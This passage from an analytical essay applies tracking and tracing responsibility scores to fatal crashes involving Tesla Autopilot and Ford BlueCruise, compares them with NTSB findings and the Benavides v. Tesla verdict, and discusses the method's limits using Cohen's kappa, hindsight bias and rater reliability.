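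The final report also ruled out cruise control. Cruise control could reach only about 30 mph on that road, according to the passage Electrek quotes, but the car had accelerated from 39 to 67 mph shortly before the crash (Engadget's *NTSB*). Shepardson and Jin reported that the car's data showed no use of Autopilot while this driver owned it. The trip from his house to the curve where he left the road was about 550 feet. NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

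The table compares a sheet based on the early reports with one based on the final findings. The scores here and below are worked illustrations. The columns are operational control (A), involvement (B), understanding and use (C) and awareness of responsibility (D).

| Evidence | Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reports | Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| | Owner, not in the driver's seat | 0 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 0–5 |
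| | Tesla's designers | 0 | 2–3 | 5 | 2–4 |
| Final findings | Driver | 5 | 5 | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Based on the early reports, the pooled and single-person scores are both 2 to 3. The range is narrow, but the reports were wrong about what happened in the crash. An analyst relying on them would have concluded that Tesla's designers were best placed to answer for it, and would have graded tracking as unmet because Autopilot was running on a road without lane lines. Autopilot could not run on that road, so on this point the car responded to the road as it should have.

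The ranges did not help because they cover uncertainty about what people understood, and the mistake was about who was driving. The common scoring sheet assigns a range of 0 to 5 where evidence is missing. An analyst who distrusted the police statement could have applied that rule to the software's operational control and to everything about the driver. Both results would then have been 0 to 5, which fairly summarizes what anyone knew in the first few days. Calvert and colleagues took a similar risk by relying on police statements for Laguna Beach.

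The corrected sheet gives the driver a result of only 1 to 2, which is a problem because drunk driving is the case that gave tracing its name. The result is low because the scores describe people as they were at the time of the crash, when alcohol had reduced this driver's ability to act on what he knew. For an intoxicated driver, the analyst should add a second score for the last time he was sober and could foresee that he might drive. This driver would probably get 4 or 5 on both C and D at that point, although the findings do not include when he decided to go out.

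### San Antonio and Philadelphia: a camera that watches the driver

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode, which Ford restricts to limited-access highways it has approved. The NTSB had asked Tesla for this kind of restriction after the Williston crash.

It had also gone beyond torque-based monitoring. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds. If the driver does not look back, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes. The details below come from the NTSB report of March 2026.

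| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Obstacle | Honda stopped in the centre lane | Hyundai and Toyota stopped in the left lane |
| Deaths | Honda driver | Hyundai and Toyota drivers |
| Ford driver | No sign of intoxication; looking at the navigation screen | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14–0.19 g/dL; probably using a phone |
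| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Monitoring system's assessment in the last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 4 seconds and at the road for 1, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These glances were too short for him to recognise a stationary car, but any glance of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. The Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds.

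The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That slightly overstates how concentrated his looking away was, because the look that set off the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact. The pattern is still clear, and Euro NCAP's newer test requires systems to warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. But the count resets after two continuous seconds of looking at the road, and the data do not show whether he did this between the two alerts, so it is not certain that a stricter system would have warned him again.

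The camera failed in a different way with the Philadelphia driver. It recorded, with high confidence, that her eyes were on the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact. A single image, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later put a person of similar height in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time.

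The NTSB infers that she probably held the phone that way to avoid alerts. This is plausible, but investigators never interviewed her, could not examine the phone and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. They also could not determine how long she had a clear view of the stopped cars, because another car had swerved around them just ahead of her. Without that car in the way, she would have had about 5 seconds at her actual speed and nearly 8 at the speed limit.

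### Why neither Ford slowed down

Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph because, like Uber and Tesla, it was worried about false alarms. At long range, the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit.

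Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but it would activate only at the highest of six levels of confidence in a hazard. In Philadelphia, the system registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level. The same record from San Antonio is missing because the module failed to save it. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of sensors to respond reliably to a stationary car at high speed at night.

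Ford's speed control also contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Drivers could use BlueCruise without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and even with that function on, they could set the car to go up to 20 mph over the limit. The car could therefore have entered the work zone at 65 mph with the function working as designed.

### The findings on Ford and its drivers

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors were the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of the effects of alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction caused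 by her overreliance on the system and misuse of it. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed control with BlueCruise.

The camera's weaknesses do not appear in either statement, whereas the NTSB had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor in Mountain View. They do appear among the findings, and three of the six recommendations concern them at least in part:

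- NHTSA should require monitoring that adds up short glances away, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and keeps the time before each alert short.
- Ford should make the same changes in its new vehicles.
- The guidelines that the NTSB wants from the Department of Transportation should cover monitoring and the combined use of safety systems, as well as speed.

The other recommendations are that NHTSA set the new recording rules and require automatic notification of manufacturers after a crash, and that Ford keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit speeding. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. It could not have corrected its design in response to either crash before learning of it.

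According to KVIA, a Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford designed the system. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when Newsday reported on it.

### Did better monitoring help?

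| Crash | Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| | Driver | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 3–4 |
| | Ford's designers | 0 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| | NHTSA | 0 | 0–1 | 3–4 | 1–4 |
| Philadelphia | Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| | Driver | 1–2 | 3–4 | 0–2 | 2–4 |
| | Ford's designers | 0 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–4 |
| | NHTSA | 0 | 0–1 | 3–4 | 1–4 |

The pooled and single-person scores are 3 to 4 for both crashes. The single-person score for Delray Beach and Mountain View was 2 to 4. The low end is a point higher here only because the designers' low score on D is 3 for Ford, compared with 2 for Tesla. Ford enforced a limit on where drivers could go hands-free and installed a camera, which is better evidence of accepting responsibility than warnings in a manual. Its designers do not get a 5, because they let drivers speed and switch off emergency braking.

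The drivers score no better than the Tesla drivers did. The San Antonio driver had driven the car more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB thought he understood the system's limits, although he would not have learned the most relevant one from the manual. He still did not use that understanding in time. Monitoring could raise a driver's score on C if it made him look up for long enough to act, but here the alerts prompted brief glances at most. The Philadelphia driver's low score partly reflects alcohol, so she should also be scored as a sober driver, but there is too little evidence to do that.

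In both crashes, as in Mountain View, the tracking grade for responding to a driver who has stopped supervising is "partly met". The cars gave alerts but then treated the drivers as attentive, so the camera interrupted their disengagement without ending it. The grade for responding to the stopped vehicles is "unmet".

Two crashes cannot show how often the camera prevented others. The NTSB considers gaze tracking combined with torque sensing better than torque sensing alone, and both Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, but these ratings do not measure how many crashes the system prevents. Ford reported 35 incidents to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, but an incident rate cannot be calculated from the reports because they lack a figure for miles driven.

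### Key Largo and Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, a man was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, with Autopilot on. Near Key Largo, the road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. He had dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through the junction at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side of the road (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The crash killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside the Tahoe and severely injured her boyfriend.

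The driver had also pressed the accelerator to go faster than the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking, according to Expert Institute. This supported Tesla's defence that he had caused the crash. Its lawyers also stressed that he had accepted responsibility from the first day. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about a system that only assists the driver, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

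In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and presumably assigned the other 67 per cent to the driver. The award against Tesla was $242.57 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. The other $42.57 million was compensation. If that was 33 per cent of the victims' losses, the jury put the total losses at about $129 million.

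Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The plaintiffs say the agreement refers to all the compensation, which would put the limit at about $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and business groups backed it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The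 appeal was still pending at the time of that report.

### Why shares of fault are not tracing scores

The jury's percentages are a poor check on the tracing scores, although they are the only published numbers for responsibility in any of these crashes. The Tempe prosecution ended in a plea by one person and did not divide responsibility. An illustrative sheet for Key Largo shows why the comparison fails.

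| Agent | C | D | Lower of the two | Jury's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1–3 | 3–5 | 1–3 | 67%, presumably |
| Tesla's designers | 5 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 33%, for the company |

The driver gets at least 1 on C because he could override the car's speed, and no more than 3 because he was not watching the road. His early acceptance of responsibility supports a fairly high score on D, although it came after the crash. Tesla's designers get the same scores as in the Delray Beach crash. Converting the midpoints, 2 for the driver and 3 for Tesla, into shares of fault would give the driver 40 per cent and Tesla 60 per cent. The jury assigned Tesla less than half of the fault. The scores and the verdict measure different things, so neither shows that the other is wrong.

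The jury's shares must add up to 100 per cent, so one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Tracing scores have no fixed total. If the driver had taken a good course on Autopilot, his score on C might have risen with no change in what Tesla's designers knew. Two people can both score 5, and everyone involved can score 0. A score of 0 for everyone would indicate a responsibility gap, which cannot be shown in percentages because a jury that divides fault must assign all of it.

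A tracing score also differs from a share of fault in that it measures whether someone was fit to answer for the system, however well they behaved, rather than what they did wrong and how far it contributed to the harm. Two engineers could discover the same defect and fully understand their responsibility for it, but one reports it and does everything she can to get it fixed, while the other hides it. They could have the same scores on C and D, but a jury would have reason to blame only the one who hid it. No formula can therefore turn a tracing score into a share of fault, because the same score would have to produce two different shares.

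Tracing scores and shares of fault often rank companies in the same order, because knowing about a danger usually makes it worse to ignore it, but they can rank drivers differently. Bending down to look for a phone made the Key Largo driver less able to respond, which lowers his score on C and can therefore reduce his tracing score. It was also a large part of what he did wrong, so it can increase his share of the fault.

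## Where the scores and the investigators agree and disagree

The NTSB's findings are easier to compare with the scores than the Key Largo verdict was, because the NTSB, unlike a jury, does not have to divide fault into shares. It can criticise a driver, a company and a design in the same report without one criticism reducing another.

The table below makes twelve comparisons, three for each of the four main crashes. For the person at the wheel and for policy and oversight, it uses the tracing scores for understanding and use (C) and awareness of responsibility (D), both out of 5. For design, it uses the tracking grades. "Policy and oversight" covers employers, regulators and road agencies, as well as Tesla's decisions about where drivers could use Autopilot. The last column uses four marks:

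- **Agreement:** the scores are low for the same failing that the NTSB describes.
- **Partial agreement:** both point to the same person or organisation, but for partly different reasons.
- **Disagreement:** the scores are high, or rise, where the NTSB is critical.
- **Silence:** the NTSB has a finding, but the scores offer nothing definite to compare with it.

The marks, like the scores, are worked illustrations, and another analyst might change several of them.

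| Crash | Subject | Scores | What the NTSB found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Driver | C 1–3, D 3–4 | Inattentive; relied too much on Autopilot and did not understand its limits | Agreement |
| | Policy and oversight | Tesla C 4–5, D 2–3; NHTSA C 2–3, D 1–3 | Both should act on road limits; neither named in the probable cause | Partial agreement |
| | Design | Crossing truck: unmet; driver not supervising: partly met | Allowed long disengagement and use on unsuitable roads | Agreement |
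| Tempe | Safety operator | C 1–3, D 3–4 | Distracted by her phone; knowledge of the automation not a factor | Partial agreement |
| | Policy and oversight | Uber's managers C 1–3, D 2–4; Arizona C 0–1, D 1–2 | Poor risk assessment and supervision; weak state oversight | Agreement |
| | Design | Person approaching the lane: unmet; person in the lane: partly met | Did not predict her path; withheld hard braking; Volvo's systems switched off | Agreement |
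| Mountain View | Driver | C 1–4, D 3–4 | Distracted, probably by a game; relied too much on Autopilot | Partial agreement |
| | Policy and oversight | None for Apple or the California agencies | No phone policy at Apple; damaged barrier neither reported nor repaired | Silence |
| | Design | Lane and barrier: unmet; driver not supervising: partly met | Steered out of the lane; monitored the driver ineffectively | Agreement |
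| Delray Beach | Driver | C 1–4, D 0–5 | Inattentive; relied too much on automation | Silence |
| | Policy and oversight | Tesla C 5, D 2–4; NHTSA C 3–4, D 1–4 | Tesla did not limit where the system worked; NHTSA did not develop a way to check | Disagreement |
| | Design | Crossing truck: unmet; driver not supervising: unmet or partly met | Allowed the driver to disengage | Agreement |

The scores agree with the NTSB's findings in six of the twelve comparisons and partly agree in three. They agree on design in all four crashes, but on the person at the wheel in only one crash and on policy and oversight in only one.

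### Design

The scores and the investigators agree on design because Calvert and colleagues apply their test to the car and driver together, and the NTSB also treats an attentive driver as part of how partial automation is supposed to work. In each crash, the automation could not deal with the danger ahead, and the design did too little to make sure a person would.

Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, came closest to the Delft view in a statement published with the agency's Williston report. He wrote that the aviation industry first introduced automation simply because the technology existed, then learned from experience to judge it by how well people and machine performed together. Hart thought that Tesla had not given the human side enough weight. Very few owners read the manual, and some who do will still experiment to see how far the car can go. He concluded that the car itself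 had to enforce its limits.

Hart also raised the problem of cars that stop in their lane when the driver ignores repeated warnings. Stopping responds to the driver's inattention, but on a fast road it may cause a collision with the traffic behind. An analyst could grade the car as responding to the driver's inattention but failing to protect other traffic, which would show a conflict that a single "yes" or "no" for tracking would hide.

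The scores would be closer to disagreement with the investigators if they were compared with NHTSA's conclusion, because NHTSA identified no defect in the same Williston design. Neither agency was applying the standard for tracking, so agreement with one of them partly shows that its question happens to be closer to the Delft one.

### Policy and oversight

The Tempe scores match the NTSB's finding that the people running Uber's test programme did not understand the risk of complacency and seldom checked for it. The NTSB organises its criticism around the safety management system, a concept it takes from aviation. Such a system has four parts: a policy that sets out methods and responsibilities, a process for finding where new safeguards are needed, continual checks on whether the safeguards work, and training and communication. The NTSB found Uber deficient in all four.

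Tracing scores cover these failings only indirectly, because the scores rate individuals and a safety management system belongs to an organisation. Suppose every manager at a test company understands complacency and accepts responsibility for it, but each assumes that a colleague is reviewing the camera footage. The managers might all score 4 on C and D, but nobody would be checking the operators, and the NTSB would criticise the company. Uber was short of both expertise and procedures, so the scores agreed with the NTSB's findings, but they might not agree at another company.

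The scores and the investigators disagree outright only on the Delray Beach crash. Tesla and NHTSA received higher tracing scores because of what they had learned from the Williston crash, while the NTSB criticized them more strongly because of the same history. Anyone using tracing to find the failings that most worried the investigators would have been misled.

This disagreement also depends on which half of the theory, tracking or tracing, the analyst uses. The table would show agreement if it compared the NTSB's criticism with the tracking grade for crossing traffic, which is "unmet". Because the two halves can lead to opposite grades for the same conduct, an analyst could make the theory look more successful by choosing the better match each time. To prevent this, the table uses the same half for a given subject in every crash, even where the other half would match the investigators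 better.

The lack of overlap for Mountain View has a simpler cause. The NTSB's summary lists recommendations to NHTSA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, SAE International, Apple and other makers of portable devices. Of these, only NHTSA has tracing scores. Tesla is not on the list, although it had yet to answer two recommendations from 2017. Much of what the NTSB wanted to change after this crash concerned phones and employers, which have little to do with who understood or could control Autopilot.

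### The person at the wheel

The NTSB included the driver's or operator's inattention in the probable cause of all four crashes. It did the same for a fifth crash in Culver City, California, where a car using driver assistance hit a stationary fire truck in January 2018. Investigators can explain such a crash by asking what an attentive person would have done, but an analyst using tracing must also ask whether this person was fit to be in charge of the system.

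The two questions can have compatible answers, as they do in Tempe. The NTSB found nothing wrong with the operator's knowledge, and her score on C is low only because she had shown little ability to stay attentive. The scores are therefore consistent with the NTSB's findings about her lapse, but the lapse counts as evidence about her fitness for the job only in the scoring.

The published Delft verdict is further from the NTSB's. Calvert and colleagues were unsure whether the drivers had enough training and knowledge, but the NTSB's final report shows that the Tempe operator did. The Delft group's "no" for the driver under tracing can still be justified, but in her case only by the claim that people cannot monitor automation well enough.

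Williston is the only crash in which the scores fully agree with the NTSB about the driver, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The NTSB formally found that he did not understand the system's limits, but in the preceding analysis the investigators wrote that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the manual's guidance. Only not knowing of the guidance would be a lack of understanding. If he had read the warnings and ignored them, he would resemble the drivers in Tempe and Mountain View, who knew enough but did not act on it, and the mark would change to partial agreement.

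The difference between the two questions matters most when choosing a remedy. If inattention caused the crash, the obvious response is to keep drivers attentive, and the NTSB has asked for better monitoring and tighter limits on use. But better monitoring may not be enough if hardly anyone is fit for the role. Calvert and colleagues mention two proposals from other researchers that are more radical: never relieving drivers of the actual driving tasks, and skipping the levels of automation that depend on an immediate human response.

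The Delft group has the stronger argument in one respect, because naming a lapse again explains little when it appears in crash after crash and research predicts it. What allowed the lapse to continue is a more useful explanation, and the NTSB usually lists it among the contributing factors. But "unfit" is too strong a word for the Mountain View driver, who had corrected the same steering error a month earlier. Crash records also do not show how often drivers step in successfully.

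### Trucks, pedestrians and barriers

The scores do not clearly account for three of the NTSB's findings: the truck drivers' failure to yield, the pedestrian's impairment and the damaged barrier.

The truck drivers are the largest omission, because the NTSB names them first in both Florida crashes. At Williston, investigators examined whether the road had encouraged the truck driver to hurry. They found that the median gap could hold his entire 72-foot vehicle and that he could see farther than design guidelines recommend. They also had his blood tested. None of this evidence could change a tracking grade or a tracing score for the Tesla.

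An analyst could widen the system to include every vehicle at the junction. Tracking would then work reasonably well, because the Tesla's approach was a reason for the truck to wait and the truck did not respond to it. Tracing would not work well, because the truck driver would score close to 0 on C for knowing nothing about Autopilot, even though drivers don't need to understand another car's software to give way to it. He broke an ordinary traffic rule, which is not the kind of problem the theory was built for.

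The radio links that the NTSB wants would let a car's software take some account of trucks, because it could act on a truck's signal even if the camera and radar missed the trailer. In the Williston report, the NTSB criticised NHTSA for leaving heavy commercial vehicles out of its 2017 proposal for such links.

The tracking grades cannot reflect any responsibility the pedestrian in Tempe bore for the crash, because they concern how the vehicle responded to her. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, but thought drugs might explain her decision to cross. Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, argued that everyone bears some responsibility for their own safety.

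The same facts are useful for scoring tracking, however. Landsberg noted that nearly 75 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in darkness and more than 70 per cent between junctions. The NTSB also cites its own study of 15 pedestrian crashes, in six of which alcohol or other drugs had impaired the pedestrian's decisions. Someone crossing between junctions at night, perhaps while impaired, is therefore a typical victim. The NTSB counts such behaviour as a contributing factor, while an analyst scoring tracking would treat it as something designers should have prepared for.

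The barrier at Mountain View appears in the tracking grades, but neither tracking nor tracing separates what causes a crash from what makes it worse. The NTSB made that distinction, linking the barrier only to the severity of the driver's injuries. The agency issued a separate recommendation on the underlying problems while the investigation was still under way (NTSB, 2019).

The barrier and the car's failure to respond to it receive the same score, "unmet." The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect such a barrier. Better detection might have prevented the collision, whereas a repaired barrier could only have made it less severe.

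An analyst can also mistake a missing safeguard for one that would have helped. The truck at Williston had no side guards to stop a car from passing underneath. The NTSB concluded that guards would probably have made little difference, because manufacturers typically test them at 35 mph and the Tesla was travelling at 74. Their absence could still look like another unmet reason, since a car may always hit the side of a trailer. A tracking grade records whether anything responded to a danger, so an analyst needs engineering judgement like the NTSB's to say whether a response would have mattered.

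### Who had accepted responsibility beforehand

The scores cover whether anyone had accepted moral responsibility for the system before the crash. The NTSB does not investigate this question, and the answer is seldom needed to explain a collision.

The NTSB comes closest to addressing whether operators accept responsibility for a death when it criticizes Uber because its operators had not individually acknowledged the phone ban. After the crash, Uber made the ban a separate document for each operator to sign. The NTSB saw this as part of a stronger safety culture, in which people know the rules and follow them. But whether a person has signed a rule does not show whether they accept responsibility for a death.

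Likewise, the finding that Uber's head of operations also handled safety shows that someone was assigned responsibility for safety. It does not show whether anyone at the company would have said, the day before the crash, that they would be answerable for a death on the test route.

Nobody collected this evidence, so the scores for D are less certain than those for C. Across the 13 sets of scores for people and organisations in the four crashes, the average gap between the low and high scores is 1.6 points for C and 2.2 for D. Interviews after a crash would help only a little, because anyone facing a lawsuit or prosecution has good reason to be cautious about accepting responsibility. A company could record more reliable answers before testing begins by asking each person what they would accept responsibility for and whether they have the authority to stop the vehicle.

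### Why the totals cannot rank the crashes

Every verdict on tracking and tracing in Calvert and colleagues' table is "no". If a method always finds a failure, its results will agree with any critical report, whatever the report criticises.

The NTSB's findings are also repetitive. The agency writes that some of its key findings were "common across most of the investigations" of automated vehicles. Its *Partial Automation Investigations* lists the limitations of driver monitoring and the lack of guidelines for partial automation among the issues in the 2024 Philadelphia crash. Both issues also appear in the Tesla investigations.

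The common scoring sheet allows more variation, but its totals still do not separate the crashes. The single-person score is 2 to 3 for Williston, 1 to 4 for Tempe, and 2 to 4 for both Mountain View and Delray Beach. All four ranges include 3, and the two Ford crashes and Key Largo also fit a score of 3, so the evidence is consistent with the same single-person score for every crash. The pooled score ranges all include 3 as well. These figures would give a regulator almost no help in deciding which company to examine first.

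The separate tracking grades are more useful. They show, for example, that Autopilot's lane keeping failed in Mountain View, while the problem in the Florida crashes was crossing traffic. But the grades for the central danger, such as the truck or the barrier, are again much the same across crashes, because the list includes only crashes in which a car hit something or someone it should have avoided.

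### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for this kind of agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares the observed agreement between two assessors with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

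A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In a hypothetical set of 20 crashes, investigators find a design failure in 18 and clear the design in the other two. Method A finds a failure in all 20. Method B finds a failure in 16 and clears the design in four, including the two that the investigators cleared.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
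| Method and investigators both find a failure | 18 | 16 |
| Both clear the design | 0 | 2 |
| Only the method finds a failure | 2 | 0 |
| Only the investigators find a failure | 0 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 90% | 74% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.62 |

For Method A, the expected agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. For Method B, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. Both methods match the investigators in 18 of 20 cases, but only Method B gives the two cleared designs a different result from most of the others.

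Method A's result does not depend on the particular numbers, because observed and expected agreement are equal, and kappa is 0, whenever one assessor always gives the same verdict and the other's verdicts vary. If both assessors give the same verdict in every case, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This happens in the four comparisons on design, where the scores and the NTSB's findings both indicate a failure every time. Perfect agreement on these four crashes therefore does not show whether the method could recognise a sound design.

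The same problem affects the whole table, because the NTSB made a criticism in all twelve comparisons. If each assessor's verdict is reduced to "criticised" or "not criticised", no set of scores could produce a kappa above 0. Adding more crashes of the same kind would make the agreement look better supported but would not solve this.

Method A's 18 correct verdicts may each be well founded, and a kappa of 0 does not show that the method is wrong. But a method that gives the same verdict for every crash will match the investigators whenever they reach that verdict, so the matches are no evidence that Method A can distinguish a vehicle under control from one that is not.

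A better comparison would include factors that investigators examined and ruled out. The NTSB's reports contain some of these, but the scores don't cover most of them, such as fatigue, mechanical failure and highway design, which the NTSB ruled out at Williston. The Tempe operator's knowledge of the automation is an exception. The NTSB ruled it out as a factor, and she would have scored 4 or 5 on understanding alone, so that score would match the NTSB's finding.

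## How much the agreement proves

Outside design, the scores fully agreed with the NTSB in only two comparisons, and that agreement is unsurprising because both scores were based partly on the NTSB's findings. The Williston driver gets 1 for understanding because the NTSB found that his pattern of use showed a lack of understanding. Uber's managers get 1 partly because the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency.

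### Shared evidence

An analyst could avoid this by using the facts in an NTSB report and ignoring its findings, but the investigators still decided what to measure and whom to interview. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) lists dependence on the official report as the first limitation of accident studies in general. If the investigators get a fact wrong, the analyst repeats the mistake and the two still agree. For example, the Tempe operator's lawyers say that the NTSB confused her two phones. If it did, anyone who works from its report would confuse them too.

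However, people can draw different conclusions from the same facts. The CIEHF disputed two of the conclusions in the NTSB's Mountain View report. In the Delray Beach comparison, the scores rose where the NTSB's criticism became harsher. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the theory's reasoning from the facts is similar to the investigators', but it is no evidence that the facts are right.

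Analysts can also use sources other than the NTSB. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) analysed 48 reports on the Tempe crash, of which 18 came from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. His summary includes reports that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible, and that staff who noticed a safety problem could not halt testing. Both bear on what the operator could do about a danger. However, press accounts are harder to check than the NTSB's data, and Macrae acknowledges that some of the reporting on this crash is contested.

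### Knowing how it ended

Investigators and analysts also both know that somebody died, so both may be prone to hindsight bias and outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate what people could have foreseen, and outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how likely each possible result had been. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57 per cent.

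In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgements about precautions. About a quarter of people who considered a flood precaution in advance thought a city should pay for it. Among those who considered the same evidence after a flood, 57 per cent thought the city had been negligent not to.

The closest parallel to crash analysis in research on outcome bias comes from medicine. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Like NTSB investigators, the anaesthetists were experts judging their own field.

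The scores for the Mountain View driver show how the outcome of a drive can affect the scoring. His scores for understanding and use range from 1, for doing nothing on the day of the crash, to 4, for apparently correcting a similar error in February. He behaved differently on the two mornings, so the lower score is not simply bias. But tracing is about whether he was fit to supervise the car, and his fitness can hardly have changed that much in under a month.

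These biases would tend to make the analyst and the investigators harsher together, which raises agreement without making either of them more accurate.

The best defence against hindsight bias is evidence that existed before the crash, such as Uber's training for people who cross away from crosswalks and the video of the Tempe operator's glances. Those glances would have been just as long if the road had stayed empty. Appicharla thinks safety researchers can overemphasise hindsight bias and so take too narrow a view of other biases.

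This defence works well for establishing what people knew, but less well for judging how much it should have worried them. Uber's engineers made many design decisions, and the rule that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions stands out now because it mattered on the night of the crash. An old document can prove that the rule existed, but it can seldom show how serious the rule would have looked among all their other decisions.

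### Would two analysts give the same scores?

There appears to be no published test of whether two people who score the same crash for tracking and tracing reach the same result. The closest check in the Delft group's work followed a simulator experiment by George and colleagues. Two coders decided whether each of 57 factors, such as strong steering resistance, was present in the participants' written answers. Both coders marked 38 factors as present and they disagreed on the other 19, so they agreed on 67 per cent of the factors.

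Cohen's kappa for this result is −0.20, which is worse than chance. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, is 0.54. The two measures differ because they calculate chance agreement differently. Both coders marked more than 80 per cent of the factors as present, so chance agreement is 72 per cent under kappa. Under AC1 it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share marked as present, which gives 28 per cent.

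The coders never both marked a factor as absent, perhaps because a factor that neither had noticed was unlikely to be listed. A list of only crashes has a similar defect, since it leaves out drives that did not end in a crash.

Researchers who judge other aspects of driving agree somewhat more often. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people judged whether automatic braking had been justified, and all three gave the same rating to more than two thirds of the activations. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to the raters seeing only a replay from above, without the driver's view or the behaviour of surrounding traffic. Crash analysts also have limited information when they infer what a dead driver understood.

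One remedy is to average several raters. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) does this for ratings of how ready drivers were to take over, and measures the reliability of the average as follows:

reliability = V / [V + (B + E) / k]

A single rater's reliability is V/(V + B + E), and the reliability of the average of k raters is V/(V + (B + E)/k), where V is the real variation between cases, B is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others, and E is random error. If V is 1 and B and E are both 0.6, a single rater's reliability is 1/2.2, or 0.45, which is poor by the usual standard, while the average of five raters has a reliability of 1/1.24, or 0.81, which is good. The averaged ratings in the study were also in the "good" range, after an adjustment for strict and lenient raters.

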